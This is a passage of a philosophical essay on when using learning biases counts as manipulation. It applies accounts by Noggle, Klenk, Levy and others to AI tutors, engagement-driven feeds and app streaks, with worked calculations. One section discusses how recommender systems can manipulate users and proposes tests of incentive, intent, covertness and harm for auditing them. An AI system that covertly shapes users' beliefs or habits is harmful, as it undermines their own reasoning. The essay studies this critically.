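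Barnhill also compares two uses of the smell of cookies. A homeowner bakes some before an open house so that visitors will feel like making an offer, and a bakery puts a fresh batch in an open window. The smell affects people in the same way in both cases, but only the homeowner manipulates them, because the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie and a poor reason to buy a house.

Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is still too broad. Suppose an adviser tells a president that invading another country would get him re-elected, and the president invades. The president has fallen badly short of the norms for compassion, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has given him advice rather than manipulated him. She therefore adds that the influence must make people fall short in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or probably aren't in the case at hand. The word "typically" lets her count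 it as manipulation when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. The patient is better off, but giving in to flattery doesn't usually serve people well.

Barnhill admits that the result is cumbersome, but it yields a usable definition of a weakness as a trait or disposition that makes someone likely to fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in her interest. She also allows for weaknesses that exist only in certain contexts. For example, giving extra weight to recent lunches is sensible if the café may have changed its cook, but it becomes a weakness when someone arranges the lunches to exploit it.

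Pressure is harder to explain as causing a mistake, because a parent who buys the phone after forty requests need not believe anything false or feel anything excessive. Noggle's Mistake Account of 2025, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds a second kind of mistake to cover such cases. Trickery gets people to adopt a faulty state of mind, while manipulative pressure works when and because they act akratically, meaning against their own judgement of what is best. The parent buys the phone while still thinking it is a bad idea.

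### Using a bias to produce a true belief

These accounts can handle the flashcard tutor, which the view that manipulators exploit vulnerabilities could not classify well. If manipulation consists in causing mistakes, then using a regularity in how people learn is legitimate when it leads to a more accurate belief or a more fitting habit. The tutor's method is legitimate because the student ends up knowing what the words mean, even though she still forgets as fast as before.

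The same idea gives definite answers about confirmation bias. Recall the person who learns at a rate of 0.3 from good news about her favourite café and at 0.1 from bad news. Half the lunches there are good, but her estimate V settles at 0.75. Now suppose that she relies on a guide who passes on other diners' reports and can choose which ones. If a share p of the reports she gets are good, her estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

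0.3 · p · (1 − V) = 0.1 · (1 − p) · V

V settles at the true value of 0.5 only if p is 0.25, so the guide should pass on every bad report and hold back two out of three good ones. The café's owner could instead pass on every good report and hold back two out of three bad ones, which would raise p to 0.75 and the estimate V to 0.9.

| Reports she gets | Share that are good | Where her estimate settles |
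|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Guide's selection | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Owner's selection | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Every report in the table is true. The guide and the owner edit the same set of reports and rely on the same bias, but the guide removes an error of 0.25, while the owner increases it to 0.4. If only mistakes matter, the guide has done nothing wrong, though it is less clear that the visitor would approve of what he did if she found out.

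### The right answer with evidence missing

A tutor can do to a pupil what the guide does to the visitor. Suppose tutoring software teaches that all objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Its designers notice that pupils who watch an accurate clip of a coin and a feather dropping in a classroom often answer the next question wrongly. They remove the clip, and more pupils reach the right answer.

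Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this kind of influence "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim and sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified. She knows of some accurate evidence that the other person might see as counting against it, and she deliberately leaves it out because she fears it will mislead him. Finally, he has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The designers meet all five conditions if their pupils assume that the lesson includes the evidence that matters.

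Breakey thinks that rational manipulation is usually wrong between adults. The other person hasn't agreed to it and probably wouldn't, since people generally want to judge for themselves using all the evidence they consider relevant. The persuader also takes over some of the reasoning that the other person should do. An ordinary sales trick leaves people free to step back and think the matter over, but rational manipulation interferes with the material they would use to do so.

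Beliefs that people reach this way are also fragile in practice, because the missing evidence may turn up later. A pupil who has never thought about air resistance can lose confidence in the lesson, and in the tutor, the first time she drops a feather. She still has the gap in her understanding that made the clip confusing. Showing her the clip and then explaining air resistance would have taken longer, but her belief could then have survived seeing the feather fall slowly.

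The guide's selection of reports produces the right estimate only while the visitor remains biased. If she learned to give good and bad news equal weight, the same reports would lower her estimate to 0.25, and the guide's correction would then cause an error.

Not every omission counts. A teacher with ten minutes left may skip the feather because something else matters more, and putting the strongest evidence first is fine. Jurors know that courts keep some facts from them, so they can allow for it. Breakey also accepts that teachers sometimes withhold evidence from children precisely because it would mislead them, and suggests calling this "rational curation". He doesn't think it is wrong, partly because children have a weaker claim to run their own intellectual lives, and partly because schooling should gradually make them able to judge what their teachers did. He takes the second reason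 from the philosopher David Godden, who holds that interfering with someone's beliefs for their own good should eventually leave them able to understand and endorse the interference.

By that standard, the physics tutor's omission could be acceptable for a ten-year-old if the tutor returns to the feather the following year. An adult taking the same course would have more reason to complain, and so would the ten-year-old later on if the software never returned to the subject because its pupils were already getting the answers right.

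Massimo Renzo's 2025 account helps to explain how something can be wrong even when a person reaches the correct answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks that manipulators exploit people's ability to deliberate rather than disabling it. A pupil who generalises from a tidy set of examples is reasoning, and the designers who tidied the set relied on that, as does any teacher who picks a clear example. On Renzo's account, the designers manipulated her only if they also meant her to reason worse than she could have, which they may not have.

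### Good reasons for bad purposes

Some people seem to be manipulated without making any mistake. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming and knows that most voters don't. She asks pollsters which other policies are popular and makes a persuasive case for those. We can even suppose the policies are the right ones. Her supporters vote for good reasons, and once in office she starts on the emissions policies that most of them oppose. In another of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends that time giving her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will believe him, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie.

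Gorin thinks both cases involve manipulation, because manipulators care about what reasons can get people to do, not what those reasons justify, and so will use a good reason if it works. Someone who sides with Noggle could reply that each case contains a mistake, since the friend wrongly thinks her adviser is honest and the voters are wrong about what the candidate cares about. That reply seems fair for these cases, but it doesn't answer another of Gorin's objections, that Noggle overlooks manipulators who sincerely think that what they are getting others to do is right. For example, a doctor might describe a treatment by its survival rate rather than its death rate to help a severely depressed patient make the choice she would make when well. The doctor isn't trying to bring about anything that falls short of his own ideals.

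In later work that the encyclopedia quotes, Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". An influence tracks reasons if it would change when the reasons changed. The candidate's speeches track the polls rather than reasons, because she would have argued for worse policies if the polls had favoured them.

This describes engagement-driven feeds well. A feed may be full of useful cooking videos, but only because they keep people on the platform longer. If quarrels between neighbours held people's attention better, the ranking would change, even though nobody's reasons for cooking or quarrelling had changed. The word "deliberately" in Gorin's definition is harder to apply, since the ranking software doesn't deliberate.

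### Influence that is careless about reasons

Michael Klenk drops the idea that manipulators aim at any kind of failure. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence, which has two parts:

- the manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- the manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

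One of Klenk's examples is a woman who works in online marketing and has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to have doubts. The advertisers haven't hidden anything from her, and they may not have caused a mistake, since she may have reason to want a child. Klenk calls them manipulative because they didn't care whether the advertisements would help her see that reason.

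In the preprint *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk turns the idea into a test of whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the person. Someone who is really trying to persuade would have, while a manipulator would not. For Klenk, a photograph or a display of emotion can reveal a reason just as an argument can, provided that it makes the person more likely to act well because she recognises why she should. He compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true or false.

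This makes much of ordinary life manipulative. A father who gets a toddler into her coat by turning it into a game has a good reason for wanting her warm, but his method doesn't reveal it. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't use "manipulative" as a condemnation. He thinks that whether manipulation is wrong depends on what people owe each other in the situation, and that parents owe their children more explanation as the children get older.

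The definition seems to cover a tutor that optimises only test scores. Suppose it has two lessons on comparing fractions. One uses a number line to show why 3/4 is more than 2/3. The other has pupils multiply crosswise and pick the side with the bigger product, without explaining why this works. The tutor will choose whichever lesson raises next month's average score more, even if the difference is one mark. By Klenk's test, the method is careless whichever lesson the tutor chooses, because it would have used that lesson even if the lesson had explained nothing.

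Klenk considers a gentler version, on which influence is manipulative only if the influencer doesn't care whether the *result* is reasonable for the person. Under this version, a tutor whose makers care about what children know might not be manipulative. Klenk rejects it because someone who cares about the result but not about how people get there still seems manipulative to him. The gentler version would also make a company manipulative if it put up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine without caring about its readers' lives.

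A pupil who is shown the number line does not seem to have been manipulated just because the software might have shown her something else. Her lesson is as good as the same lesson from a devoted teacher. That possibility does matter to a school deciding whether to buy the software, because a small change in the exam could lead the software to replace all its explanations with tricks. Klenk's test therefore seems more useful for judging systems than for judging individual lessons.

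Klenk's test also suggests a fix. Teachers could approve a library of lessons that each explain their subject, and the software could then pick whichever approved lesson raises scores most. Teachers would have left out any lesson that revealed no reasons, so the software's choice passes the test even though its objective is still to raise scores. Students would lose whatever marks the excluded tricks would have added.

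### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Noggle's 1996 definition doesn't apply to a ranking program. The program has no opinion about which beliefs are true or how angry anyone should be, so it can't attempt to make people violate norms that it accepts. Some philosophers already prefer to judge mistakes by an objective standard. That would help, because the program would no longer need to accept any norms, but the requirement that it attempt something would still be a problem.

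The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. One could say that manipulation never requires a state of mind, or that it always does and therefore programs don't manipulate. According to the encyclopedia, many readers will probably dislike both. Others say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is only "manipulation-like". One could also hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care over how their software would influence people.

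Even human manipulation can involve little intention. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only aim to get their way while being reckless about how, and that they need not realise they are doing this. The encyclopedia also describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and that is plausibly their purpose, but Joan has no conscious plan to cause guilt.

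Klenk's account suits optimisers better than the others do because the only aim it requires is that users do something, such as come back tomorrow. Designers write that aim into the objective. Whatever they leave out of the objective, and don't impose as a limit, has no effect on what the program selects. It would be odd to call the program negligent, since it is incapable of caring. Its behaviour is best treated as evidence about the people who wrote the objective, who could have cared.

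Gathering such evidence requires breaking the accusation into checkable parts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each can be framed as a practical question about a recommender.

A recommender has an incentive to change its users if changing them would raise its objective. Engineers can test for this incentive by simulating two populations, one whose tastes respond to what they see and one whose tastes stay fixed. The incentive exists if the best strategy for the first group scores higher because it changes their tastes. Curmei and colleagues found such an incentive in their simulation, but a crude system may never learn to exploit it.

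A system can have intent without having a mind, in the sense that changing the user is part of why it selects what it does. Engineers could test for this by retraining the recommender without rewarding it for engagement that results from changed tastes. If it then stops showing a certain sequence of posts, the change in taste was part of why it showed that sequence. If it still shows the same posts, the change was probably a side effect.

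Whether an influence is covert depends on what users know about it. Researchers could ask users what decides the order of the posts they see and how that order is likely to affect them, then compare the answers with how the system works. They would have to decide in advance how much detail users need to get right, which was also a problem for the hidden-influence view.

Judging whether a feed harms its users requires a standard from outside the system. The company's engagement figures aren't enough, because an extra half hour on the feed may have been good for the user. The company could give a random group of users a chronological feed and compare them with other users on sleep, the accuracy of their beliefs about the news, or how they feel about the evening they spent.

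Klenk's test would add a fifth check. A platform might be able to send a user either "Ana answered your question about the train" or "You have a new notification". From the first message, she can tell whether she has any reason to open the app. If the software switches to the vague message as soon as that wording brings more people back, and nobody at the company has ruled that out, the company is disregarding her reasons in the way Klenk describes. Companies that routinely compare wordings would already have the data for this check.

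### Which reasons count

All these accounts depend on what a person has reason to do, which philosophers understand in several ways. Her reasons might be those she would recognise given what she already believes, or those that exist whether or not she knows of them. They might concern only her own good or also include morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, until someone settles which reasons matter, it is difficult even to evaluate the view that manipulators interfere with people's ability to track them.

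Klenk gives an example in which the choice makes a difference. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. There is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart trusts only sources that support Donald Trump. Bart also loves donkeys and believes that anyone associated with them belongs in office. The donkey is the symbol of Biden's party, so Kelly talks about donkeys and Bart changes his mind. Bart has moved closer to the right vote if we judge by the reasons that really exist, but further from it if we judge by the evidence available to him. His belief about donkeys does support his new choice, though nobody would call it a good reason. Klenk isn't sure whether Kelly has manipulated him.

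It can also be hard to tell whether a recommender has led someone into a mistake. A man who watches repair videos until two in the morning, with a meeting at nine, may be acting on a real interest and learning something true. A designer will find a large mistake if lost sleep counts, but none if only the man's beliefs do. The question is easier for a tutor, because schools and students have usually agreed on what the student is there to learn. A company could lose that advantage by adding goals that the student never agreed to.

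### Streaks and weakness of will

The Mistake Account treats pressure as manipulative only if it works through weakness of will. Streaks sometimes work this way, by leading people to act against their own judgement. For example, a woman may think at ten to midnight that she should go to sleep and that one more easy lesson will teach her nothing, but do the lesson anyway to keep her 200-day streak.

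Another user may think about it and decide that the streak is worth five minutes, because she is proud of it and breaking it might sap her motivation for weeks. The company has given her something to lose, and she has responded sensibly. If that is manipulation, it doesn't work through akrasia. The same is true of the parent who decides, at the fortieth request, that an afternoon's peace is worth the price of a phone. The encyclopedia, citing Cohen, leaves open whether Noggle's claim about akrasia will prove convincing, and cases like these suggest that it won't cover all pressure.

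Barnhill describes the missing kind of case but sets it aside. A couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want. The other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. Giving in may now be the right thing to do, because refusing would disappoint the children. Barnhill calls this manipulating a situation rather than a person, and says she has no account that covers both. The streak is at least partly the same kind of manipulation. A learner who skips Spanish on the first day misses only a lesson, but one who skips it on the two-hundredth day also loses the streak, which the company invented.

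Klenk's test can handle both users. The test is whether the company would have used streaks even if they did nothing to show people why they should practise. A reminder that a learner is about to forget last week's verbs passes easily, but a flame icon with the number 200 beside it probably doesn't.

### The tutor, the feed and the streak

The flashcard tutor in Case A causes no mistakes. The card shows the student the correct translation, and the timing helps her remember it. Klenk's test is harder for the tutor to pass, because the tutor picks times for their effect on recall, and the timing doesn't reveal any reason to learn the word. But the student already has her reasons and chose the tutor as a way to act on them, much as she might set an alarm clock. If the tutor counts as her own instrument, nobody else is influencing her. Even if it counts as somebody else's influence, it would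 be the permissible kind.

The accounts give different answers for case B, the feed. On the mistake account, whether the user is manipulated depends on the post. Pictures of a friend's wedding leave her with accurate beliefs and fitting feelings, but a run of one-sided reports can distort her political views, as the café owner distorted the visitor's estimate. On the carelessness account, the whole feed is manipulative, wedding pictures included, as long as engagement alone decides what appears. Its designers can't excuse themselves by pointing out that some post has to come first. The encyclopedia's reply to a similar defence of nudges is that passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

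In case C, the verdict on the streak under the Mistake Account can change from one evening to the next. When the learner wants to practise and the number gets her started, it leads to a fitting habit, and Noggle would not object. When she knows she should be asleep, the same number is manipulative pressure under the Mistake Account. When she decides the streak is worth keeping, Noggle would find no mistake, though Klenk could still object if the company would have used the streak whether or not anyone learned Spanish.

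## The view that many learning biases are ways of responding to reasons

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges mostly work by giving people reasons, and that the quick, often unnoticed processes by which people respond to nudges are a form of reasoning. Streaks, striking first examples and well-timed flashcards all influence people without offering an argument. If Levy is right, they can still work through a person's reasoning, so a tutor that relies on repetition or order need not bypass the student's reasoning.

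### Defaults as advice

Levy counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to make people more or less inclined to believe or do something according to how strong the reasons really are. The process can be fast and unconscious. For example, workers save more for retirement when their employer sets a higher default rate. Levy thinks they take the default as an implicit recommendation, while critics attribute the effect to inertia. Following such a recommendation is often sensible, since whoever chose the rate probably knew something about pensions.

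Levy makes the same point about a study of lung specialists. When researchers described a patient to one group, 54% ordered a CT scan. When they told another group that the scan was already on order, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers saw this as a bias, because they thought only clinical information should decide whether a patient needs a scan. Levy answers that a qualified colleague's decision is also evidence about the patient.

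People rely on defaults more when they are tired or distracted. Levy argues that this is a reasonable response rather than laziness, because someone who can't assess the options well at the moment is in the position of a non-expert, and non-experts should give more weight to advice. Thinking longer doesn't always help. In one study he cites, expert handball players chose worse options when they had more time.

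Levy accepts that these processes can misfire. In Australia, where voters must number every candidate, about 0.7% of all votes come from people who number the list from top to bottom. Candidates' positions are alphabetical or random, so they are no guide to quality. Levy still thinks people's preference for the top of a list comes from a process whose function is to pick up recommendations.

Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to this argument but finds it incomplete. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would have to call that a misfire of the process as well. Parmer argues that nobody can judge this claim without knowing what the process does when it works properly, and that words like "fast" and "effortless" describe only its symptoms.

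Andreas Schmidt defended nudging in the same year with a different argument. He holds that a way of deciding is rational if it reliably gets a particular person what she wants in a particular kind of environment. Schmidt and Engelen (2020) explain in *The ethics of nudging* that sticking with defaults can be entirely rational when whoever sets them serves one's interests. Someone who redesigns an environment to suit the way people decide can therefore make them more rational. Schmidt and Engelen think that many companies do the opposite, and that social media often exploit people's weakness for instant rewards.

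Schmidt's defence fits the flashcard tutor well, because the tutor adapts its schedule to the student's memory. But both defences depend on the claim that these quick processes suit some environment. Research on learning can test that claim. It also describes what several of the processes do and when they go wrong, which is some of what Parmer finds missing.

### What forgetting, habituation and confirmation bias are good for

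Forgetting can be useful, because a memory that kept everything equally ready would be slow to search. In 1991, the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler asked whether memories fade about as fast as they stop being useful. They examined words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults spoke to young children, and the senders of Anderson's email. In all three records, the longer an item had been absent, the less likely it was to appear next. This likelihood fell steeply at first and then more slowly, much as human recall does.

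On this account, a student forgets the Spanish word for "spoon" within a week because most words that don't come up for a week won't come up soon after. This harms her if she has an exam in June, because nothing in her daily life indicates that she will need the word. A flashcard tutor shows it to her at intervals, and she remembers it much as she would if it kept coming up in conversation.

Habituation saves attention. Suppose someone starts with no idea whether a warning light will be on or off. After finding it off n times in a row, she could put the chance of finding it off again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. Finding it off again then gives her log₂((n + 2)/(n + 1)) bits of information, which is 1 bit on her first look, 0.13 after ten looks and 0.03 after fifty. Finding it on after fifty looks would give her 5.7 bits. So it makes sense for her response to fade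 while the light stays the same and to return when it changes.

Tuning out a repeated stimulus becomes harmful when the stimulus can still matter. A nurse who has heard fifty false alarms from a monitor may be slow to react to a real one, because it sounds the same as the false ones.

Confirmation bias seems harder to defend. With learning rates of 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.1 for the rest, it led a diner to overrate one of two equally good cafés. But suppose that one café really is better, with good lunches 60% of the time against 40%. If she eats at her favourite and hears about the other, her estimates settle at these values:

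| Learner | Estimate of better café | Estimate of worse café | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 for the better |
| Biased, favourite is the better café | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 for the better |
| Biased, favourite is the worse café | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 for the worse |

Now suppose that moods and distractions can shift her comparison by up to 0.5 on any given day. Without the bias, she will often end up at the worse café, because shifts of that size can easily overturn a gap of 0.20. With the bias, she will never leave the better café once she has settled on it. She will sometimes leave the worse one, though, and a run of good lunches elsewhere may then change her mind. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* gives a similar explanation, in which exaggerated differences protect people from their own erratic choices. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making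 in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports that the benefit can extend to groups of simulated learners, but only when the bias is moderate.

The last row of the same table shows the danger of the bias. If the two cafés swapped cooks, a biased diner who had correctly favoured the better one would still rate her old favourite twice as highly as its rival. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* reviews simulations in which the bias likewise helps most when the odds stay the same and less when they change.

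Learning more from confirming experiences can also sustain a groundless expectation. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* considers people who see an uninformative cue suggesting that a stimulus will hurt a lot or a little. The cue may still affect how much the stimulus seems to hurt. With unbiased learning, people's expectations should approach the true average and the cue should lose its influence. But if they learn more from experiences that match the cue, its influence can persist or even grow.

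### How much the latest evidence should count

For recency, it is possible to calculate exactly how strong the effect ought to be. Suppose a café's quality drifts, changing each night by a random amount with variance q. Each lunch gives the diner a noisy reading of that quality, with noise of variance r, because even a good kitchen has bad days. Let P be the variance of her uncertainty just before lunch. Eating there reduces it to Pr/(P + r), and the night's drift adds q again. Once these two effects balance,

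P = Pr/(P + r) + q, which gives P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

The best steady learning rate is then

K = P/(P + r)

This K takes the place of α in the café rule. It is high when the café changes quickly relative to the noise in each lunch. With r = 10, K is about 0.27 when q = 1 and about 0.03 when q = 0.01. The diner should give the ten latest lunches 96% of the weight in the first case and 27% in the second. The rate of 0.3 in the earlier example looked like a bias for a café that never changes, but it would be right for one with q of about 1.3.

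A rate that is too high or too low makes the diner's estimate less accurate. The numbers below are the average squared error of that estimate just before her next lunch.

| Café | Learning rate 0.27 | Learning rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes quickly (q = 1) | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Hardly changes (q = 0.01) | 1.6 | 0.3 |

A strong recency effect is therefore the right response to a changing world, where someone without one would make large mistakes. It is less clear whether people adjust their learning rate to suit the situation. Several experiments have found that people learn faster when a task becomes unstable, as they should according to the formula, but Palminteri and colleagues found no adjustment. They suggest the results differ because the earlier experiments clearly separated stable and unstable phases, whereas their own participants faced different conditions at the same time. A feed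 also mixes fast-changing news with slow-changing facts, so its users may find it hard to adjust.

### When someone else chooses the order

Someone who thinks manipulators exploit vulnerabilities has a good reply to this. The formula for K holds only if nobody arranges the café's good and bad days around the diner's way of learning, and the designer of a feed or an AI tutor may arrange a user's experiences in that way.

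Suppose the diner uses a rate of 0.27, starts with an estimate of 0.5, and reads five good reports and five bad ones. She ends at 0.81 if the good reports all come last, and at 0.19 if the bad ones do. In a random order, the five good reports have only a 1 in 252 chance of all coming last, but an owner who controls the order can put them there every time. Giving later reports more weight made sense because they were a better guide to what the kitchen is like now. Once the owner has held back the good reports, she can't learn anything about the current kitchen from a report's position.

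This reply suggests checking whether the designed environment keeps the link between a cue, such as an item's position in a sequence, and some fact that matters to the learner. A person who learns from experience relies on the cue because the two usually go together.

| Regularity | Cue | Fact it usually goes with | Design that breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | The item came later | It describes the present better | A feed that serves old posts as if they were new |
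| Forgetting | The item hasn't come up lately | She is unlikely to need it soon | A course that drops a topic until the exam |
| Habituation | The stimulus hasn't changed | There is nothing new to learn from it | An old notification in a new colour |
| Confirmation bias | Most of what she hears supports her choice | The choice was a good one | A filter that removes contrary reports |
| Reward sensitivity | A reward followed the action | The action is worth repeating | Points for opening an app |

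The link can be artificial. Outside the flashcard app, the word for "spoon" may not have come up for a month, so it returns regularly only because the tutor repeats it. But its return is still a sign that the student will need it, since she has an exam. Natural links can also break. Levy notes that people may have evolved to react to reports of violence while living in groups of about 150, where such a report usually meant danger nearby. Worldwide news coverage has broken that link, though nobody intended it to, and a news app that said how far away an event was would partly restore it.

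Levy can accept most of this. He says that people can subvert someone's autonomy by designing an environment that presents bad reasons, just as they can by lying. He denies only that this bypasses reasoning. His brief version of the argument, *Nudges and Reasoning* in Practical Ethics, ends by advising us to pay more attention to who is nudging us and whether we should trust them. On Levy's view, the owner's trick is more like a lie than hypnosis, which explains why it can be wrong even though the diner is reasoning as well as she can.

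The test also handles a case that Parmer finds troubling. Parmer proposes three rules for responsible nudges. A nudge should trigger a rule of thumb that suits the situation, the rule of thumb should involve the person's own view of her reasons, and she should be able to stop following it when she sees a better reason to do something else. A grocer could obey all three and still put his most profitable snacks at the entrance and the better snacks by the till, relying on customers to sensibly take the first snack that is good enough. Parmer calls this manipulation through people's own good reasoning.

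Taking the first acceptable snack is a good policy if those further on are unlikely to be much better. That may be roughly true in most shops, but this grocer has put the lower-quality snacks first, so his customers' policy is no longer sensible. The test therefore detects a fault that examining their reasoning would miss.

It is less decisive when someone breaks a link for the learner's benefit. The honest guide corrected a diner's confirmation bias by holding back two out of three good reports, but the diner could no longer take the mix of reports as a sign of the café's quality. Designers should have to justify breaking a link, and the guide might be able to.

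Teachers often have to do something similar. Parmer mentions students who accept bad arguments, such as "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet, so it rained." To such a student, the wet street is a good reason to believe it rained, and the teacher has to get her to follow a rule that goes against her own view. She arguably agreed to this by taking the course, but Parmer isn't sure that her agreement settles the matter, because the student couldn't know in advance which of her habits the teacher would correct.

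### Whether people recognise the advice

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Thomas Douglas doubts that people who respond to a nudge are responding to advice. He imagines a woman who takes every receipt she finds on the ground as a recommendation to visit the shop that issued it. If someone did drop a receipt as a recommendation, she would be right only by accident. To recognise a recommendation, people have to be at least somewhat sensitive to whether anyone is making one.

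Douglas cites an experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues, who made healthy food more prominent at a train station. The nudge worked equally well whether or not they told customers its purpose, and only 3 of 91 participants correctly identified it afterwards. Douglas thinks that if people were following advice, stating the intention clearly should have made the nudge more effective.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because customers who already took the arrangement as advice would have learned little from the explanation. A better experiment would tell some customers that a snack company had paid for the best positions. If the effect shrank, people would be doing what Levy describes and would have some protection against misleading cues. If it didn't, they would be treating a paid position the same as a dietitian's choice. Parmer knows of no study that directly tests whether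 people's own view of their reasons can interrupt a nudge in this way.

### A drug that makes people thirsty

Douglas's main argument is that Levy's and Schmidt's defences would justify too much. He describes a prison cafeteria that is so cool that prisoners drink too little. To improve their health, the staff spray the air with a hormone the body produces when it lacks water, and some prisoners take a cup of water they would otherwise have left. The staff tell the prisoners about the spray and its purpose, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat.

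Schmidt's defence seems to cover the spray. Thirst is a fairly reliable guide to when people should drink, and the hormone makes it more reliable in a cool room. Levy's defence might cover the spray too. If fruit at eye level expresses the thought that prisoners have a reason to eat fruit, then the spray expresses the thought that they have a reason to drink. We can also suppose that the hormone works much better on prisoners who are short of water, so their responses closely follow their reasons. Yet many people would deny that the staff are treating the prisoners as rational agents. Douglas concludes that defenders of nudging must either find a relevant difference between nudging and the spray or accept that drugging people without their consent can sometimes treat them as rational.

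The test of preserved cues shows only a partial difference. Thirst is a cue that usually goes with the body's need for water. A hormone that made every prisoner thirsty, including one who had just drunk a litre, would break that link. But if the hormone worked only on prisoners who needed water, it would pass the test, because it would strengthen a link that the cool room had weakened.

Most of us would still object to the spray, probably because the staff put a drug into people's bodies without asking. Douglas notes that this may violate a right to bodily integrity. If that explanation is right, an influence can respect people's ability to respond to reasons and still be impermissible. Likewise, a company that sent perfectly timed vocabulary cards to people who had never asked to learn Spanish couldn't defend itself by pointing out how well the cards suited their memories.

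### Keeling's newspapers

Geoff Keeling also objects on grounds of respect, but to an earlier paper. Levy (2017) defended "nudges to reason", which are meant to make people more receptive to evidence. In *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics*, Keeling argues that Levy fails to show that these nudges respect people's autonomy.

Levy's *Nudges to reason* describes an example from Keeling in which a government requires newspapers to publish articles from a different political perspective. Keeling thinks this doesn't take seriously readers' ability to decide for themselves how to weigh political evidence. Levy replies that if the government does this openly, readers remain free to skip the articles. If it does so secretly, it is deceiving them, and defenders of nudges don't have to defend deception. He adds that any complaint about unwanted information would apply equally to arguments, since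 they can also include things people would rather not hear.

Levy seems right about the open policy. The secret version deserves more attention than he gives it, because a feed's designers could easily do the same with good intentions. To counter a user's confirmation bias, they might secretly add posts that challenge her views. The posts might all be accurate, but if she assumed that people she follows had shared them, she would overestimate how many of those people had changed their minds. A label such as "from outside your network" would prevent that mistake and leave her free to ignore the post.

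### Which cues the three products keep

The flashcard tutor in Case A preserves the most important cue, because it repeats words the student wants to know, and her memory responds appropriately by retaining them as words she will need. A smaller problem is that the tutor shows difficult words more often than easy ones, so a beginner might conclude that a rare word she keeps forgetting is common in everyday Spanish. A note on each card saying how common the word is would solve this. If the company sold extra repetitions to advertisers, the tutor would fail the test outright, because it would repeat brand names for payment rather than for the student's needs.

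Each cue in Case B, the feed, has to be judged separately. Many users probably take the top post as something like a recommendation, and in a sense it is one, but the feed selected it to hold their attention, and posts that do so are only sometimes worth reading. Old posts mixed in with new ones make position a less reliable sign of how recent a post is, though a visible date helps.

We can measure the link between how often a user meets an opinion and how common it is. Suppose half of the posts about a housing plan from accounts a user follows agree with her, but 80% of those the feed shows her do. With the learning rates from the café example, her confidence would settle at 0.92, compared with 0.75 if she had seen them all. She would have been overconfident anyway, but the feed has removed most of the evidence that could have lowered her confidence. Neither Levy nor Schmidt would have to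 defend the feed's selection of posts.

In case C, the language app, a growing streak is an accurate sign of a learner's persistence but a poorer sign of her progress, because a very easy lesson extends it as much as one that taught her the past tense. The company could make the streak a better sign of progress by extending it only when she recalls something she was likely to have forgotten. The reminders pass if the app sends them when she is about to forget words, so that a message after a quiet week means she has something to review. They fail if the app sends them when she is most likely to tap.

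## The view that the learner's own judgement decides

Someone who starts getting perfectly timed Spanish cards without having asked for them can complain that nobody consulted her. One view of manipulation treats that complaint as central. Under this view, software may use a learning regularity if the person accepts the goal and would approve of the method if someone explained it to her. Such informed approval, whether of an influence or of the change it made, is called reflective endorsement.

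This view doesn't require anyone to define vulnerability or settle which reasons count. A student who wants to learn Spanish vocabulary will probably be pleased to find out how her flashcard tutor schedules the words, while a man who has lost three evenings to a feed may be less pleased to find out how it ordered its posts. But tutors and feeds both change people, and may change the standards by which people judge them.

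### From better results to a right

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the best-known version of this view in *Nudge* (2008). They wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A cafeteria that puts fruit first meets this standard if its diners are happy with the result, even if a dietitian would disagree with their choices.

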